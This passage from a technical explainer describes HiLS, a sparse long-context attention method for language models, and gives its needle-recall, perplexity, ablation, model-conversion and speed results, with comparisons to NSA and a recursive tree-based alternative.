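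The output depends on the estimates, so training on the prediction loss can correct them by adjusting the landmark query, the keys and the searching query. Chunks outside the top 32 get no gradient, but a training text of 8,192 tokens has only 128 chunks, so the layer reads about a quarter of them at every step.

Heads that share keys also select the same chunks, as in NSA. HiLS ranks each chunk by the largest share of attention that any of these heads would give it, rather than by the sum of their scores, so it keeps a chunk that matters to only one head.

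### Query calibration and HoPE

HiLS adds a learned correction to the query when it scores chunks:

$$\hat{s}_c = \frac{(q + \Delta q) \cdot k'_c}{\sqrt{d}} + H_c$$

A small two-step projection computes $\Delta q$ from the current token's vector. Attention inside the selected chunks still uses the plain query $q$, so the model can use different queries to select chunks and to read them. This query calibration also ties the scores less closely to the derivation, because the loss falls when scores lead to better predictions, even if they don't match the mass that full attention would have given the chunks.

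The second addition is a partial rotary encoding. *HoPE* (2024) keeps the fast rotations of RoPE and replaces the slow ones with components that do not depend on position. In the small HiLS models that Hu and colleagues later trained, a pair of numbers stays fixed if it would take more than 4,096 tokens to complete one turn. With RoPE's base of 10,000 and vectors of 64 numbers, this leaves 23 rotating pairs and nine fixed ones. The rotating pairs complete at least two turns within 8,192 tokens, so a longer text produces no new angles. The fixed pairs can match content at any distance.

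### Recall from 8K to four million tokens

Hu, Wei and colleagues trained 345-million-parameter models from scratch on about 30 billion tokens, using texts of 8,192 tokens. The selective models have a window of 512 tokens and retrieve 2,048 more. "Exact selection" in the tables ranks chunks by their true attention mass, which requires reading every key. The first table shows the percentage of single needles found.

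| Attention | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, HoPE | 100 | 99 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliding window, 512 tokens | 18 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| NSA, RoPE | 49 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact selection, HoPE | 100 | 99 | 98 | 46 | out of memory |
| HiLS, HoPE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

The second shows perplexity for the same models.

| Attention | 8K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
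|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, RoPE | 4.96 | over 100 | | |
| Full, HoPE | 4.95 | 6.42 | over 100 | |
| Sliding window, 512 tokens | 8.95 | 9.01 | 8.44 | 8.47 |
| NSA, RoPE | 5.01 | 7.62 | 11.75 | 19.14 |
| Exact selection, HoPE | 4.94 | 3.94 | 8.67 | out of memory |
| HiLS, HoPE | 4.94 | 4.34 | 4.71 | 5.95 |

HiLS found 100% of single needles at one million tokens, 97% at two million and 96% at four million. A text of four million tokens has about 65,000 chunks, from which each query selects 32. On a harder test with six needles and two questions, HiLS scored 95% at 8K tokens and 89% at four million. Its score on variable tracking fell from 72% to 43%.

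At 8K, NSA missed half of the needles, although its perplexity was only 1% higher than full attention's. The window's perplexity was much higher here than in most earlier comparisons, so these test texts must depend unusually heavily on distant context.

The needle scores also depend on training for the task. Hu, Wei and colleagues turned 5% of the training samples, roughly 190,000 texts, into retrieval tasks like those in the tests, because such small models can't follow instructions they haven't seen. Every model in the table was trained this way, so the comparison between designs is fair. But, as with HSA, the 96% at four million tokens is for a task the model was trained on, with no more competing needles than at 8K.

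Hu and colleagues repeated the small-scale experiment in November. Their HiLS model found 99% of single needles at 512K tokens and scored 52% on variable tracking. This supports the original result, although the two papers share three authors.

### Which parts matter

Hu, Wei and colleagues also trained versions with one or more parts changed. All of these use HoPE.

| Version | Single needle, 8K | Six needles, 8K | Variable tracking, 8K | Single needle, 512K | Six needles, 512K | Variable tracking, 512K |
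|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete HiLS | 100 | 95 | 72 | 99 | 91 | 66 |
| Landmark's key as the summary | 100 | 93 | 69 | 83 | 83 | 52 |
| No query calibration | 99 | 77 | 49 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| Landmark's key, no query calibration | 96 | 79 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One shared query instead of landmarks | 99 | 80 | 35 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Average key as the summary | 92 | 68 | 29 | 24 | 2 | 1 |

The average key did worst at 8K, as the four-token example suggests. Surprisingly, query calibration mattered more at 512K than the approximation that motivates the method. Using the landmark's own key instead of the approximation lowered scores only slightly at 8K and by 8 to 16 points at 512K. Without query calibration, recall collapsed on the two harder tests at 512K. Hu, Wei and colleagues suggest that calibration lets token-level attention and chunk selection use different queries, but say they do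 not fully understand its effect. Enlarging the correction from 64 intermediate numbers to 128 lowered all three scores at 512K.

The position encoding matters just as much. With ordinary RoPE, HiLS found 99% of single needles at 8K and none at 16K. A model that reads only a few chunks is still exposed to unfamiliar rotation angles, because the summaries and retrieved keys carry them. Without any position encoding, HiLS found 98% at 16K, 68% at 32K and 22% at 128K. Hu and colleagues also applied YaRN to their RoPE version without retraining, and it then found 96% at 32K and 71% at 128K. The 128K result is better than the 44% for full attention with YaRN, but far below the result with HoPE.

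Hu, Wei and colleagues think that HoPE also gives cleaner summaries, because averaging keys with different rotations blurs their content. When Tian and colleagues removed RoPE from the summaries and the selected chunks of a model with average keys, its RULER score rose from 41.9 to 55.5, which is evidence of such blurring. But HoPE stops only the slow pairs from rotating, and under RoPE these would turn by less than six degrees within a chunk of 64 tokens, so averaging would hardly have blurred them. HoPE did improve results on the harder tests at 8K, more likely because a chunk's distance from the query has less influence on its score.

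### An estimate that beats the exact value

At 128K tokens, HiLS found 99% of single needles, while exact selection found 46%. This suggests that the true attention mass is not the right basis for selection, since an estimate of it did better.

Hu, Wei and colleagues propose that compression removes noise. If each key consists of a meaningful part and a random part, averaging keys preserves the meaning they share, while the random parts partly cancel. Exact selection doesn't cancel this noise. Every irrelevant token adds a little mass to its chunk's total, and among thousands of irrelevant chunks a few will reach a high total by chance. The researchers also cite variable tracking at 8K, where HiLS scored 72%, full attention with HoPE 36% and exact selection 23%.

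The idea is plausible, but the paper's results give reasons to treat it as a hypothesis. A plain average should cancel the most noise, yet it scored lowest of all the versions with HoPE at 8K. Finding a needle also requires a summary roughly like the one in the example, which puts 95% of its weight on one token and so cancels almost no noise.

Exact selection also lacked query calibration, so the comparison changes two things. Without calibration, HiLS was worse than exact selection on single needles at 32K (88% vs. 98%) and better at 128K (71% vs. 46%). Compression may therefore help at long distances, but much of the lead comes from the separate search query. Giving exact selection the same calibrated query would separate the two effects.

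HiLS also lost its advantage in variable tracking when Hu, Wei and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Full attention scored 94% at 8K, and HiLS scored 91%. Full attention can evidently learn the task, even with the noise, if the model is larger and trains for longer.

Selecting chunks by their exact attention mass seems to work very well at lengths the models were trained on. Tian and colleagues extended their models to 32K tokens and fine-tuned them on retrieval tasks. At that length, selecting by exact mass scored 90.1 on RULER, and full attention scored 90.4.

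### Native Sparse Attention at two scales

NSA scored 49% on the easiest test, at a length it had trained on, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's results. Yuan and colleagues reported that NSA had perfect needle recall at 64K tokens and a higher LongBench average than full attention. Their model had 27 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the models tested here.

Hu, Wei and colleagues argue that model size explains such differences. Most RULER tasks only require a model to find and copy something, and a larger model can carry more information through each layer, which may compensate for inaccurate selection. They therefore prefer to compare selection methods in small models, where errors show up. If they are right, however, the advantage of HiLS over NSA should also shrink as models grow. Neither paper trained both designs at large scale, so the argument remains untested.

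Part of the gap comes from the position encoding. When Hu and colleagues gave NSA the HoPE encoding, it found 89% of single needles at 8K instead of 49%, though it still dropped to 25% at 32K. They also recorded where NSA ranked the chunk with the needle. At 8K, the chunk was among the top eight somewhere in the model in 84% of cases but came first in only 29%. For HiLS, both figures were 97%.

A model can also do perfectly on one needle test and select very poorly on others. The NSA model that Tian and colleagues trained, with about 1.7 billion parameters, found every needle in RULER's easiest test, which uses repetitive filler. It found only 11% when the filler was essays, and it scored zero on the two hardest tests with several keys. This difference between needle tests doesn't explain the LongBench results of Yuan and colleagues, though.

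### Longer training

Hu, Wei and colleagues also continued training the 345M models on 10 billion tokens, in texts of up to 256K tokens. They first raised RoPE's base from 10,000 to 10 million, a common practice that slows the rotations. HiLS still found nearly all single needles, but its score on the test with six needles fell from 95% to 2% at 8K and was 5% at 256K. Full attention's score fell in the same way. The researchers suspect that the new base broke the retrieval pattern the models had learned on shorter texts.

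With the original base, HiLS scored 87% on six needles at 8K and 79% at 256K. But training on longer texts still made recall worse at the longest distances. At 512K, scores fell from 91% to 64% on six needles and from 66% to 19% on variable tracking, compared with the model trained only on 8K texts. As with HSA, longer training texts do not guarantee better extrapolation. The new data was a general mixture of long documents, so the model may also have seen fewer needle examples.

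The 1.4-billion-parameter model almost exactly matched full attention in perplexity on 8K texts (4.02) and in its average on short benchmarks. At 512K, its recall was 92% with a single needle and 99% with six. Single-needle recall was unstable, ranging from 64% to 92% across eight checkpoints and rising from 75% to 92% in the last 3,000 of 143,000 training steps, so the final figure is partly luck.

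### Converting a 7B model

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so Hu, Wei and colleagues also converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model with one full-attention layer for every three window layers. They replaced the full-attention layers with HiLS, cut the windows from 4,096 tokens to 512, and trained all the weights on about 50 billion tokens in texts of 8K tokens. A control model kept its full-attention layers but had the same short windows and training. The RULER scores are averages over three tasks.

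| Model | RULER, 8K | RULER, 16K | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | LongBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Olmo 3 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 29.0 | 59.9 |
| Control with full attention | 99.7 | 33.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 28.0 | 59.1 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 98.7 | 50.7 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 56.7 |
| HiLS, no position encoding | 99.7 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 33.2 | 56.5 |
| HiLS, HoPE | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 33.2 | 56.6 |

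HiLS with HoPE still scored 94.7 at 128K, 16 times the length of the texts used for conversion. Again, 5% of the training samples were exercises, this time drawn from the same three tasks as the test. These exercises explain why the control's score rose from 11.3 to 99.7 at 8K, but not why only one version still worked at 128K.

The differences are much smaller on LongBench, which uses more natural tasks. The control with YaRN scored 31.7, only 1.5 points below HiLS. The version without position encoding tied with the HoPE version, although it had failed completely on RULER at 64K and above. LongBench is evidently a poor measure of recall at the lengths where HoPE makes a difference.

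The conversion also lowered some scores on short texts. The HoPE version scored 2.5 points below the control on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, and about four points below it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. All three HiLS versions scored almost the same on MMLU, which suggests that the new attention caused the drop there, rather than the position encoding. Gains on other tests, mainly in mathematics and science, offset these losses, and the average over 11 benchmarks was 43.4 for HiLS and 43.2 for the control.

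A conversion that used less compute froze the model and trained only the landmark tokens and the query calibration, less than 1% of the parameters, on 5 billion tokens. Its LongBench score of 28.8 was nearly as high as the original model's, but it gained no long-range recall, scoring 2.0 on RULER at 16K.

Tencent's *HiLS-Attention-7B* provides the converted weights for download as a base model without instruction tuning, which runs only with the researchers' own code. Tencent's flagship, the 770-billion-parameter Hy4 preview, uses DeepSeek's DSA instead, according to Huxiu's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 preview* (2026).

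### Speed at long lengths

Hu, Wei and colleagues timed the 345M model on one H800 graphics card. HiLS and full attention were about equally fast at 16K tokens. At 512K, HiLS processed the prompt in 5.0 seconds, compared with 67.0 for full attention, and generated each token in 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 85.9. Both ran on the same general-purpose attention code, so HiLS would probably have a smaller lead over a version of full attention optimised by the chip's maker.

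Some of the speed comes from neighbouring queries selecting many of the same chunks. In the converted 7B model, the last 16 tokens of a 64K text together selected only about 102 of 1,032 chunks, although each could choose its own 32. The program can therefore load those chunks once for the whole group.

HiLS still compares every query with every chunk summary, so this part of the work grows with the square of the text's length. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a tree that groups 16 entries under each parent. A query scores at most 4,096 candidates per level and opens the best 256. In a text of 1,048,576 tokens, it scores at most 12,288 entries over three levels, while a query in HiLS scores 16,384 summaries and then reads about 2,560 tokens. The difference is modest at that length, but at 16 times the length the tree needs about 16,000 entries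 and HiLS over 260,000.

To solve the position problem, Wang and colleagues instead number the candidates at each level from scratch, so no distance exceeds 4,095 and the model can keep ordinary RoPE. After they converted Qwen3-4B with 0.62 billion tokens of training at 32K, it scored 60.5 on RULER at one million tokens, compared with 40.0 for the best alternative they tested. Those figures include no direct comparison with HiLS. The converted Olmo model's 94.7 comes from a shorter length and only three tasks, so the two scores do not show which method recalls more.
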